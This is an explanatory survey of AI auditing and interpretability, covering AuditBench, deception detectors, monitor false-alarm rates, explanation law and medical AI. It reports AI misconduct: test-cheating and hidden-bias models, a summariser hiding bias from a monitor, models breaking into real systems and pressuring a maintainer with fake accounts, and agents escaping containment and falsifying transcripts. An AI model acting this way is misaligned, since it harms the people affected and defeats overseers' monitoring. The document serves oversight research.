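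The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it had to make ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. The team ran it 16 times on each target with each tool.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion: the target continues a text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
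| User sampling: the target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling: the target has to begin its answer with chosen words | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

The table's results for text completion, user sampling and prefilling come from tests in which a second model wrote a varied set of inputs. When the agent had to come up with its own inputs, all three methods did about as well as ordinary chat.

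Tools that use the target's activations were less helpful. The ones tested were SAEs, activation oracles, two kinds of steering, and the logit lens, which converts intermediate activations directly into token scores. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker secrecy training, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger secrecy training, they lowered it by about 3.5 points. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger secrecy training, no tool of any kind improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

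Internal tools did help in some cases. With chat alone, the agent found one model's bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs. It found the bias in 8 runs with SAE entries about AI governance and criticism of government, and in 14 with activation oracles. But it found the bias in 15 runs with each of two prompting tools.

### From a tool's output to a correct guess

A tool could reveal relevant evidence without helping the agent, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. Its SAE entries included a good clue, an entry for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating.

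Some tools misled the agent. Models steered towards honesty often claimed faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. Agents that read Petri's reports asked the target about a third as many questions of their own as agents without the reports. The agent also neglected useful tools. In two thirds of the runs where it could use text completion but had to write the inputs itself, it never used the tool.

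This gap is a reason not to judge a tool only by whether its output contains the answer. A researcher who already knows that a model cheats on tests will easily see why an entry about programming formats matters, but an investigator who doesn't know this has to pick the entry out from many irrelevant ones and think of the right question to ask next. A more capable agent than Haiku 4.5 might do this much better, so the results are a poor guide to how useful the tools could become.

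AuditBench also provides better evidence about finding problems than about ruling them out. Every model in it has a planted behaviour, and the agent can make nine wrong guesses without penalty. The success rates therefore don't show how often the same agent would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none.

Even if it never did, a failed search would be weak evidence. Suppose 10% of models have a hidden problem. A failed search with the best tool, which succeeds 58% of the time, lowers the probability of a problem from 10% to about 4.5%. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate was 22.2%, so a failed search lowers the probability only to about 8%.

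Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the model from Marks and others' game to test natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into text. An auditing agent with these translations was better at finding the root cause of the model's misbehaviour than agents with the baseline tools. It could also succeed without the training data, which outside auditors would rarely have. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one model with one planted objective, and in AuditBench a tool's value depended heavily on how the hidden behaviour had been trained into the model.

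### Planted behaviour and ordinary training

Developers want to find problems that nobody planted, which may be harder to detect than planted ones. A 2025 study by Minder and others, cited by Sheshadri and colleagues, found that narrow fine-tuning leaves clearly readable traces in a model's activations. A model that gradually learned an unwanted behaviour from many kinds of training data might not have such traces.

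Some natural problems could also be easier to find, because nobody has trained the model to hide them. The Russian answers from the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 were plainly visible, so researchers already knew something was wrong when they used activation descriptions to find the cause. This is good evidence that the tool can help explain visible behaviour, but much weaker evidence that it can find behaviour nobody has noticed.

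Results don't transfer reliably even between different kinds of planted behaviour. Internal tools helped with models that had learned the behaviour from documents and hid it less well, but were useless or harmful with most of the others. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which of their training methods best resembles the way future models might acquire problems. They recommend testing tools on many kinds of models. This is sensible, but it can't show that any of those models is a realistic substitute for future ones.

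### Why deception detectors are hard to test

A deception detector for AI models needs to be tested on examples correctly labelled as deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have these examples. They worry most about strategic deception, in which a model systematically tries to create a false belief to achieve something. To label such a case correctly, a researcher has to know what the model believes and what it is trying to do.

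They illustrate the difficulty with animals. A stick insect fools predators only through the shape of its body. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet, then go out and play. It may have learned only that whining opens the door, without any idea of what its owner believes. A poker player, by contrast, bluffs to change what the opponent believes, and would act differently if the opponent seemed likely to see through the bluff.

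Many published examples of deceptive models could be learned responses to a cue rather than attempts to make someone believe something false. For example, a model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice has probably just learned to respond to the name. A detector that works on this model may be detecting the name, and could fail on a model that plans its lies.

Smith and colleagues give a harder case from a 2025 study of loan applications. A model summarised each application for a second model, which decided whether to approve it. The training data rewarded bias in favour of certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The summarising model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured countries more critically, which the monitor did not penalise. It may have planned to conceal the bias, or it may have acquired a habit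 of writing harsher summaries for some applicants. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely in such a narrow task, but say that nobody can tell without further investigation, so a researcher who had to label the summaries as deceptive or honest would be guessing.

Role-play causes a similar problem. Models tend to answer honestly, so researchers often elicit lies by placing them in a fictional situation that encourages lying. The model may then be following the story without intending to mislead anyone. Prompts can also appear to change what a model believes, so if a model gives opposite answers in two conversations, the second may be a lie or may reflect a changed belief.

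Smith and colleagues consider several ways around these problems:

- Researchers could test for statements that the model believes to be false, without asking about its intentions. They would still have to know what it believes.
- They could take labels from the model's written reasoning. Smith and colleagues considered this sound for models in 2025, but it becomes less reliable as models do more without writing.
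- They could plant deceptive behaviour through training. It may then be as hard to tell whether the planted behaviour is strategic as it is with an ordinary model.
- They could collect cases of deception from real use, or hope that a detector trained on simple lies also works on complicated ones.

All of these could help, but none seems sufficient to them. The problem also extends beyond interpretability, since a method that just asks the model "did you just lie?" needs the same labels.

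The most promising approach is to vary the situation. If a model tells a lie when the listener would believe it but not when the listener already knows the truth, a simple trigger becomes a less likely explanation. Each case needs its own investigation, so producing a large set of trustworthy labels would take a lot of work. Detectors of more concrete behaviour are easier to test. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect when a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. People can often check for this in the work itself, for example by seeing that the model's code passes the tests without solving the problem.

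### Rare cases and false alarms

A detector with good test results can still be of little use if the behaviour is rare. Suppose a company monitors a million conversations, and 10 of them contain the behaviour it is looking for. The detector catches 95% of the bad conversations and gives a false alarm on 1% of the others:

true alarms = 0.95 × 10 = 9.5

false alarms = 0.01 × 999,990 ≈ 10,000

The company gets about 10,000 alarms, of which 9 or 10 are real. If a person needs five minutes to check each alarm, checking them all takes more than 800 hours. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000.

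The number of alarms also can't show whether the behaviour occurs at all. A model that never misbehaved would still produce about 10,000 alarms per million conversations. That number would typically vary by about 100 between batches of this size, so nine or ten extra alarms couldn't be distinguished from chance variation.

A second check on the alarms can greatly reduce the number of false ones if its errors are independent of the first check's. If it also had the same error rates, about 100 false alarms and 9 real cases would remain. Far more false alarms will remain if both checks react to the same harmless feature, such as a discussion of hacking in a novel.

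Anthropic has published comparable figures for a monitor that detects misuse by its customers. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude assesses the safety of a conversation right after each of its own answers. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the method flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considers potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. It has run since June 2026 and has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed. It relies on Claude's written assessment rather than its activations, but the same arithmetic applies. Claude also gives each conversation a priority score to help people decide what to review first. The detection rates measure agreement with another classifier, so misuse that both overlook doesn't count as a miss.

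Detectors can also weaken when they meet inputs unlike their training data, or when a model is under pressure to evade them.

### Monitors and investigations in 2026

Despite these problems, companies have started to monitor activations. Probes are popular because they need little compute to run, and Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes". In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team now prioritises work that could improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so monitors that read only text may miss more.

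Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but its team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly describes the effectiveness and limits of many techniques as "poorly understood" in its *Technical primer* (2026) on monitoring.

Anthropic's search for security incidents shows how easily a first search can miss something. In July 2026, the company disclosed three cases in which Claude had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected it to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found these cases by using an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts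 that also involved internet access and contained a fourth incident. Staff noticed these transcripts only in August, while preparing material for the evaluation organisation METR.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is some evidence that it would have found a similar incident. It is weaker evidence about incidents that looked different, because the first scan discarded about 98% of the transcripts before Claude saw them.

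Another incident took place in AISI's own tests, where Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, this time with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, described by AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

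Lindsey says that the interpretability team put significant effort into Anthropic's assessments of both sets of incidents, because such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. AISI got some evidence about this by changing the prompt, which didn't require reading the model's activations. When AISI replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often. When asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful. A mistaken belief that the target was fictional therefore probably doesn't fully explain the attacks.

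Investigators of the year's most serious incident seem to have relied on transcripts alone. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The safety organisations METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what had happened. According to Henry, they worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and a message board the agents had used.

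The agents had looked for ways to falsify these transcripts. METR found small successful alterations in about 7% of those it evaluated and could not rule out better alterations that it had missed. Henry found none of the words "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic" in METR's 91-page report, and says they are also absent from OpenAI's 51-page report. It seems unlikely that researchers examined the model's internals without mentioning it in reports of this length.

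Preventing the break-in might not have required reading the models' internals. OpenAI says its current monitor of written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day earlier, but the monitor was not running at the time. After the break-in, activations could have provided evidence unedited by the agents, although existing methods work poorly on long tasks like this one. METR reports that it could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI said the model was not available to its own researchers either. The investigators therefore could not replay the scenario with a different prompt, as AISI did with Mythos 5.

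## Explanations for decisions about people

A rejected loan applicant depends on the lender even more than METR's investigators depended on OpenAI, because the applicant can't rerun the model with different inputs and usually sees only the lender's account of the decision.

Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan applicant partly because they are using 60% of their available credit (their credit utilisation). The bank could give the reason ("credit utilisation") or say what would have changed the result ("at 40% we would have approved the loan"). The applicant may also want grounds to contest the refusal, for example that the 60% is a mistake in the credit file, or that the model used information the bank isn't allowed to use.

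Having one of these doesn't guarantee the others. A short credit history can be the true reason for a refusal even though only time will change it. A larger deposit might secure approval even though the original deposit was normal. An accurate reason may not reveal that the figure behind it is wrong.

Clinicians, auditors and courts need explanations for different purposes. A clinician has to decide whether to follow a model's advice about one patient. An auditor wants to know how a system treats thousands of people, and a court has to establish whether the company's account of a decision is true.

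### What a US lender must disclose

A US lender that refuses credit must send the applicant an adverse action notice within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The notice must either give the specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official interpretation of this rule, says the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", which amounts to a legal requirement of faithfulness.

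The lender may not leave out a principal reason and must name the real factor even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear. The CFPB's example is the age of the applicant's car. America's Credit Unions reminds its members in *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* that it is not enough to write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet internal standards. If a lender uses both a scoring model and human judgment, the reasons must come from the stage the applicant failed.

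But a notice can meet all these requirements and still be very short. The CFPB thinks more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, the lender can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Such a notice gives a reason but does not explain how the applicant could change the result. It helps somewhat with contesting the decision because it identifies which entry to check, but it does not include the value the lender had on file.

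The interpretation gives two examples of how to choose the reasons. A lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or below the average of all applicants. Any method with substantially similar results is acceptable. Both examples require a separate score for each factor, as in a traditional scorecard. A neural network doesn't have these scores, so the lender has to compute a substitute.

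The duty still applies when the model is complicated. The CFPB said so explicitly in 2022 guidance, which it withdrew in 2025, but Shanklin and colleagues point out that the statute and the official interpretation did not change.

### How a bank's procedure picks the reasons

Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a substitute based on Shapley values, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. As Shanklin and colleagues describe it, the lender

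1. groups related inputs into factors that an applicant would recognise, such as credit history;
2. chooses a reference profile that the model would approve;
3. divides the difference in predicted risk (measured in log-odds of default) between the applicant and the reference among the factors;
4. names the factors with the largest shares.

The third step uses Baseline Shapley, or B-Shap, a version of the Shapley value that fills in missing factors from the reference profile.

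The choice of reference can change the reasons. Take a simple model in which each percentage point of utilisation adds 0.05 to the log-odds of default, and each year of credit history subtracts 0.2. The applicant has 60% utilisation and four years of history:

| Reference profile | Share for utilisation | Share for credit history | First reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barely approved: 40%, 5 years | 1.0 | 0.2 | Utilisation |
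| Very strong: 30%, 14 years | 1.5 | 2.0 | Credit history |

Both rows are correct about the model, but one explains why this person did worse than someone who only just passed, and the other explains why they did worse than an excellent applicant.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the first question better fits the law and the purpose of the notice. A notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, so the applicant should be compared with the standard for approval. One of the CFPB's examples uses applicants at or slightly above the passing score. Congress also wanted notices to teach people where they fell short, and a borderline profile does this better than an ideal one. The Wells Fargo procedure allows a borderline profile as the reference, but the researchers illustrated it with a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of every input.

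Shanklin and colleagues do not think the setting determines how to treat factors that act together. In their example, a short credit history and high utilisation add 4 to the log-odds only when both are present. Delinquency (missed payments) independently adds 3, and recent credit inquiries independently add 2.5.

| Factor | B-Shap share | Fall in log-odds if only this factor improves |
|---|---|---|
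| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would name delinquency and inquiries. If the applicant were 3.5 above the limit for approval, correcting either unnamed factor alone would be enough, but correcting either named one alone would not. If the utilisation figure were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

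Ranking the factors by their individual effects has the same weakness as masking one token at a time. When either of two bad factors is enough to trigger a penalty, removing just one changes nothing, so both score zero. B-Shap would split the penalty between them.

B-Shap divides the joint effect without counting it twice, which is a good reason to use it if "principal reasons" means the factors with the largest shares of responsibility. But the rules don't define the term that way, and the shares don't need to add up in a notice that gives no amounts. Shanklin and colleagues offer no replacement rule. Much of the difficulty comes from using one short list both to state the reasons and to guide the applicant. A lender could provide the guidance separately by rerunning the model to find a change that would have led to approval.

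### Rights to an explanation in the European Union

EU law gives more weight to people's ability to contest a decision. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

A mobile phone operator refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score indicating very good credit standing. An Austrian court saw clear signs that this information was false, since the assessment the operator received had led to a refusal.

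The CJEU held that the customer had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The explanation must let her understand which of her data the company used and how, so that she can express her view and contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to meet this requirement. A company is not excused from the duty because its system is complicated. The CJEU suggested that the Austrian court might accept an account of how far a change in the customer's data would have changed the result.

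That last suggestion suits current methods well, because anyone who can run the model can test such changes. It is less clear how a company would show that a verbal summary of a neural network's "principles" is true. The Austrian court had appointed an expert, who wanted the company to disclose the formula and the customer's value for every factor. The expert also wanted it to disclose other people's scores from the six months before and after the customer's, so that the customer could check the company's explanation for consistency.

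If a company objects that such details contain trade secrets or other people's data, the CJEU requires it to give the details to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the customer may see. A country can't simply exclude trade secrets from the right of access. The customer can then receive a short explanation while someone with more information checks it. A judge's expert could follow a scorecard's calculation by hand. The expert could also confirm a neural network's output by running the model, but would still face all the problems of testing whether an explanation is faithful.

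The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. It can also apply to a company that only supplies scores. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that, since the CJEU's 2023 SCHUFA judgment, a credit score counts as an automated decision if a lender or other third party "draws strongly" on it.

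*Article 86* of the AI Act adds a right to request an explanation when someone makes a significant adverse decision based on output from certain high-risk systems, even if the decision isn't fully automated. The organisation using the system must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. Article 86 requires only that explanations be "clear and meaningful", but *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that they must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

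The right to an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act may be unusable for now. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, left Article 86 and the Act's general application date of 2 August 2026 unchanged but postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the uses listed in Annex III, which include credit assessment, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). According to a Council of the EU document on the proposed delay, no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply. If so, nobody can rely on Article 86 before December 2027, although a claimant could argue that a system "listed in Annex III" is already covered.

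Under the amended text of the European Union's AI Act, high-risk systems already in use when the rules for them take effect will be covered only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A bank could therefore introduce a scoring model in November 2027, avoid significant design changes and remain outside Article 86, although the GDPR would still apply.

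### What an auditor can learn from explanations

Adverse action notices were originally meant in part to discourage discrimination. According to the legislative history Shanklin and colleagues describe, the theory was that lenders who must state their reasons are less likely to discriminate. This works best against a lender who knowingly treats people differently because of race or sex, since that lender has to lie in the notice. But a lender whose model has learned a proxy for race can send an accurate notice. If the model scored length of residence, "length of residence" is the right reason to give, even if it disadvantages one group far more than another.

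To find this, an auditor has to compare outcomes across groups. US credit regulation now gives less support to such comparisons. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that a rule in effect since 21 July 2026 removed the "effects test", also called disparate impact. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) describes the test as a tool for weeding out unintended bias. Creditors must still send notices, and they still may not treat applicants differently because of a protected characteristic.

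Individual explanations are a poor substitute for comparing outcomes. The fairness penalty that El Kacemi and colleagues added to their human rights classifier worsened the sufficiency of its explanations but did not shrink the disparities between demographic groups. A penalty built from shuffled word pairs, which had no sensible connection with stereotypes, had the same effect. The change in the explanations was therefore not evidence about fairness, and El Kacemi and colleagues conclude that auditors must measure fairness directly. They also cite work on hate-speech detection by Wang and others, in which explanations could flag individual biased predictions but were unreliable for choosing the fairest of several models.

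Auditors also have to consider who chooses the explanation. Shanklin and colleagues cite a 2022 argument by Bordt and others that the ambiguity of post-hoc methods lets a company select explanations that are hard to contest. In the credit example, a lender that preferred to tell people to wait for a longer credit history could use the stronger of the two reference profiles without making a false statement. An auditor could limit this by requiring the lender to commit to a method and reference profile before it sees the applications.

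### The argument over medicine

Doctors have more power than loan applicants to reject a model's output, but they have to decide whether to do so for each patient. An explanation would help them most if it showed when the model was wrong about that patient.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, argued that current methods can't adequately explain a model's decision about an individual patient. A heat map may highlight part of a lung on a chest X-ray, but the doctor still has to guess whether the model detected a sign of pneumonia, the edge of the heart or a flaw in the image. People tend to assume that the model detected what they would have looked for, so the heat map can make a bad prediction more convincing. The explanation is also an approximation with its own errors, so the doctor has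 reason to doubt it as well as the prediction.

Ghassemi and colleagues concluded that thorough validation is a better basis for trust than explanations of individual decisions. Doctors already prescribe drugs such as paracetamol because of evidence that the drugs work, without fully understanding how. Ghassemi's group still considered explanations useful for developing and auditing models, where researchers can look for patterns across many cases.

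One difficulty with this position is that validation measures average accuracy. Knowing that a system is right for 95% of patients doesn't help a doctor recognise the other 5%, who may include everyone whose X-ray carries a particular hospital's tag. Validation at other hospitals could reveal that problem, but only if someone tests the right groups. An explanation might reveal it from a single image. Shanklin and colleagues give the example of a clinician who uses an explanation to check whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, and warn that an unfaithful explanation could lead the clinician to rely on the model for the wrong reasons.

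Orgad and colleagues share the goal but accept much of the criticism of heat maps. They argue that a radiologist needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features, "not which pixels activate", and that translating a model's internal signals into such concepts remains a critical bottleneck. They also hope that doctors who report unreliable explanations will help engineers find faults in the model. Ghassemi and colleagues supported a similar use of explanations during development. The two groups still disagree, mainly about whether better methods could one day justify a single diagnosis.

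### Whether explanations improve decisions

An experiment can test whether people decide better with an explanation than with the model's advice alone. The comparison is fairest when some of the advice is wrong, because an explanation that makes people trust the model more will look helpful whenever the model is right.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour and others, 2023) tested both a standard model and a deliberately biased one. Hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged the likely causes. Advice from the standard model made them somewhat more accurate. Advice from the biased model made them considerably less accurate, and adding heat maps did not significantly reduce the harm. Some of these heat maps highlighted areas unrelated to the disease, which could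 have alerted the clinicians to the model's faults, but they did not make enough use of this information. The result supports Ghassemi and colleagues, at least for heat maps. However, the study used written cases, and clinicians who had worked with a model for months might learn to recognise its faults.

Chanda and others (2024) tested a system for diagnosing melanoma that gave explanations in terms dermatologists use, which is closer to what Orgad and colleagues want. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports that the explanations increased dermatologists' trust in the system and confidence in their own diagnoses, but did not make those diagnoses more accurate than the system's advice alone did. Extra confidence can spare patients unnecessary tests, but it is dangerous if the explanations increase it just as much when the diagnosis is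 wrong.

Gaube and others (2023) did find a benefit, in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*. Physicians diagnosed X-rays with written advice, and some also saw marks on the image showing where the problem was. Physicians who didn't specialize in reading X-rays gained considerably from the marked advice. But all the advice was correct, so the experiment can't show whether the marks would have helped them reject incorrect advice.

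*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal and others, 2021) asked people to judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law-school admission test questions with help from a model about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the model's answer whether or not it was right, and their decisions were no more accurate than when they saw only the answer and the model's confidence.

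In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos and others, 2023), participants solved mazes with a model's help. Explanations did reduce reliance on wrong advice when the maze was hard and the explanation made the model's answer easy to check. When checking the explanation took about as much effort as solving the maze, it made little difference. Anyone can check a marked path through a maze by seeing whether it hits a wall, but a heat map on an X-ray or a list of credit factors allows no such check. If the lender discloses the utilisation figure, the applicant can compare it with a bank statement, but can't check that utilisation was the reason for the decision.

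## Whether complete mechanistic understanding is achievable

Many mechanistic researchers originally wanted a near-complete account of how a model computes its outputs. Elhage and others, in a passage that testingthewaters quotes, compared their work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. This ambitious aim goes far beyond giving a rejected applicant a true account of one decision. The pragmatic aim is a partial understanding that solves a stated problem.

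The two aims have different standards of success. A near-complete account should let researchers predict what a model will do in untested situations, including rare ones. They could check the account by building a replacement from it alone and testing whether that performs about as well as the original, though nobody has agreed how close it would have to come. Pragmatic work succeeds if it helps with the stated problem more than simpler methods do. Anthropic's steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 met this standard because it made the model's alignment tests informative again. Anthropic did this without any account of how the model recognises a test, and Nanda said in a talk that the field's ambitious reverse-engineering work had not helped.

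### The sceptical argument

In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that the field should put fewer resources into mechanistic interpretability and plan on the assumption that it will fail. Their argument has three premises:

1. Complex systems resist compact explanation from the bottom up.
2. Years of work on mechanistic interpretability have produced almost no practical benefit.
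3. Studying a model's representations from the top down works better.

Hendrycks and Hiscott think AI models are complex systems, like the weather or the human mind. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by tracing every molecule, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind might take up a kilobyte, or about a paragraph, which is a billion times smaller. If such a short description captured what the model does, they argue, developers could probably have built a far smaller model. A summary also tends to leave out exceptions, and the danger often lies in how an AI system responds to unusual cases.

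The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons per token to keep most of its performance on ordinary text, which supports doubts that complete understanding is achievable. But nobody has to keep a whole account in mind at once. Engineers maintain programs with millions of lines of code by reading one part closely and relying on short descriptions of the rest. The comparison of a model's terabytes with an explanation's kilobytes rules out a one-paragraph account of the entire model, but it leaves room for a very long account that people and software can search, or a short explanation of one behaviour.

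A complete mechanistic account would only work if networks divide into parts that people can understand separately, and the evidence on that is mixed. Later layers sometimes compensate when researchers remove an earlier one, so a description of one part can depend on what the others are doing. But biologists have found plenty of mechanisms in complex systems, as Neel Nanda noted in a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin of the podcast 80,000 Hours. He added that interpretability researchers have an advantage over neuroscientists, because they can read every activation and rerun a model with only one thing changed. He also acknowledged that networks may be too complex for people ever to understand fully.

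Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent" and list findings that did not hold up. In a 2021 study of BERT, the sentences that most activated one neuron seemed to share a clear pattern, but with another dataset the neuron responded most strongly to different kinds of sentences. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months analysing how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, performed one task. They found a group of components that seemed to be involved, but these did less well when the task's format changed slightly.

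This judgment dates from May 2025 and is too harsh now. Since then, steering has exposed a failure in the tests of Sonnet 4.5, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' activation descriptions have helped Anthropic trace Claude's unexpected Russian replies to faulty training examples. Neither result required anything close to complete understanding, though, so they are stronger evidence for interpretability in general than for the ambitious aim.

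Some findings were still useful after later researchers corrected them. Nanda's example in the interview is a well-known study from David Bau's group, which edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Asked how to get to the tower, the edited model gave train directions to Rome. However, the edit may have overridden the old fact with a stronger one rather than replacing it. In later work, a model edited this way gave Rome as Barack Obama's birthplace when the question followed a sentence about loving the Eiffel Tower. It was wrong to treat the edit as a clean replacement, but the train directions are still evidence that the model connects a fact with its consequences.

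Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to work from the top down with representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop. Researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to a trait such as honesty, then strengthen or suppress those patterns. Hendrycks and Hiscott say this has made models more honest, more resistant to attack and able to unlearn dangerous knowledge. They also point out that models often keep much of their overall behaviour when researchers remove entire layers, and infer that studying single components reveals less than studying how the components are organised.

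The practical part of this premise has held up well. Simple directions and probes have repeatedly outperformed sparse autoencoders at detecting or changing a known concept, and the steering of Sonnet 4.5 also used a method of this kind. The inference from removing layers is weaker, because the result would be the same if the remaining layers compensated for the missing ones. Researchers found this compensation only by studying individual layers in detail.

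Being able to change a trait also doesn't show what changed inside the model. Nanda says unlearning should be called "knowledge suppression", because the usual methods hide what a model knows without removing it, and someone with full control of the model can easily get it back. A company that wants to publish a model's weights needs to know whether instructions for making a bioweapon are gone or only suppressed. It can test whether attackers can recover them, but an account of what the training changed would be better evidence than a list of failed attacks.

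### How the laboratories changed course

In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for more work on mechanistic interpretability. According to Hendrycks and Hiscott, he was optimistic about achieving an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. They argue that the comparison suits their own approach better, because a real MRI scan shows which areas of a brain are active but can't trace a thought from neuron to neuron. According to Longterm Wiki, Anthropic aims to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. That doesn't strictly require completely understanding a model, but it does require reliability, and in December 2026 Anthropic's team still didn't trust its activation monitors as a main defence.

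Google DeepMind's team had already become less optimistic. In his introduction to the July 2025 interview, Wiblin reports Nanda's view that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead". Nanda had gone from seeing a low chance of an enormous benefit to seeing a high chance of a medium one.

His team announced a change of approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. Its researchers now start from a goal that would make advanced AI safer, which they call a North Star, and choose a proxy task they can measure on today's models. For example, if the goal is to stop future models from recognising tests, the proxy task could be to suppress that recognition in a current model. They try the simplest methods first and develop new ones only when those fail.

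The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was one reason for the change. For much of 2024 it tried to reduce their reconstruction error while keeping them sparse. The error went down, but nobody knew how low it had to go or what a lower figure would let them do. The researchers say they learned far more once they tested predictions about practical tasks, such as whether sparse probes would detect harmful requests better on unfamiliar data. (They did worse.)

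A proxy task can be a prediction that follows from an explanation, such as the effect of a particular intervention; it need not be a practical application. Auditing games also test understanding directly. The pragmatic approach therefore allows explanations as long as someone can check them.

Nanda and his colleagues think networks have some legible structure, which drives the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics that also matter for performance. In their view, interpretability's successes have come from the legible structure, and researchers have made little progress on the heuristics. Larger sparse autoencoders find concepts that smaller ones left in their reconstruction error, so some of what current methods miss is real structure rather than noise.

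They say they can't rule out that the ambitious aim would be achieved with more time and investment, and they don't want all work on it to stop. They say that in a strict sense they are giving up on complete reverse-engineering, but they don't think making AI safe requires it.

Anthropic's team pursued the ambitious aim for longer, mainly by trying to break models into interpretable components and describe how these work together. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that the team's priorities had changed substantially over the past year. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had been difficult to achieve, while translating activations into text was proving tractable.

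Most of Lindsey's other reasons concern immediate needs. Monitors that read only text are becoming weaker, and serious incidents have created demand for investigators who can find out why a model misbehaved and explain it clearly to the public. Anthropic also wants to predict how training will affect a model's character, because alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and may change behaviour only in narrow contexts.

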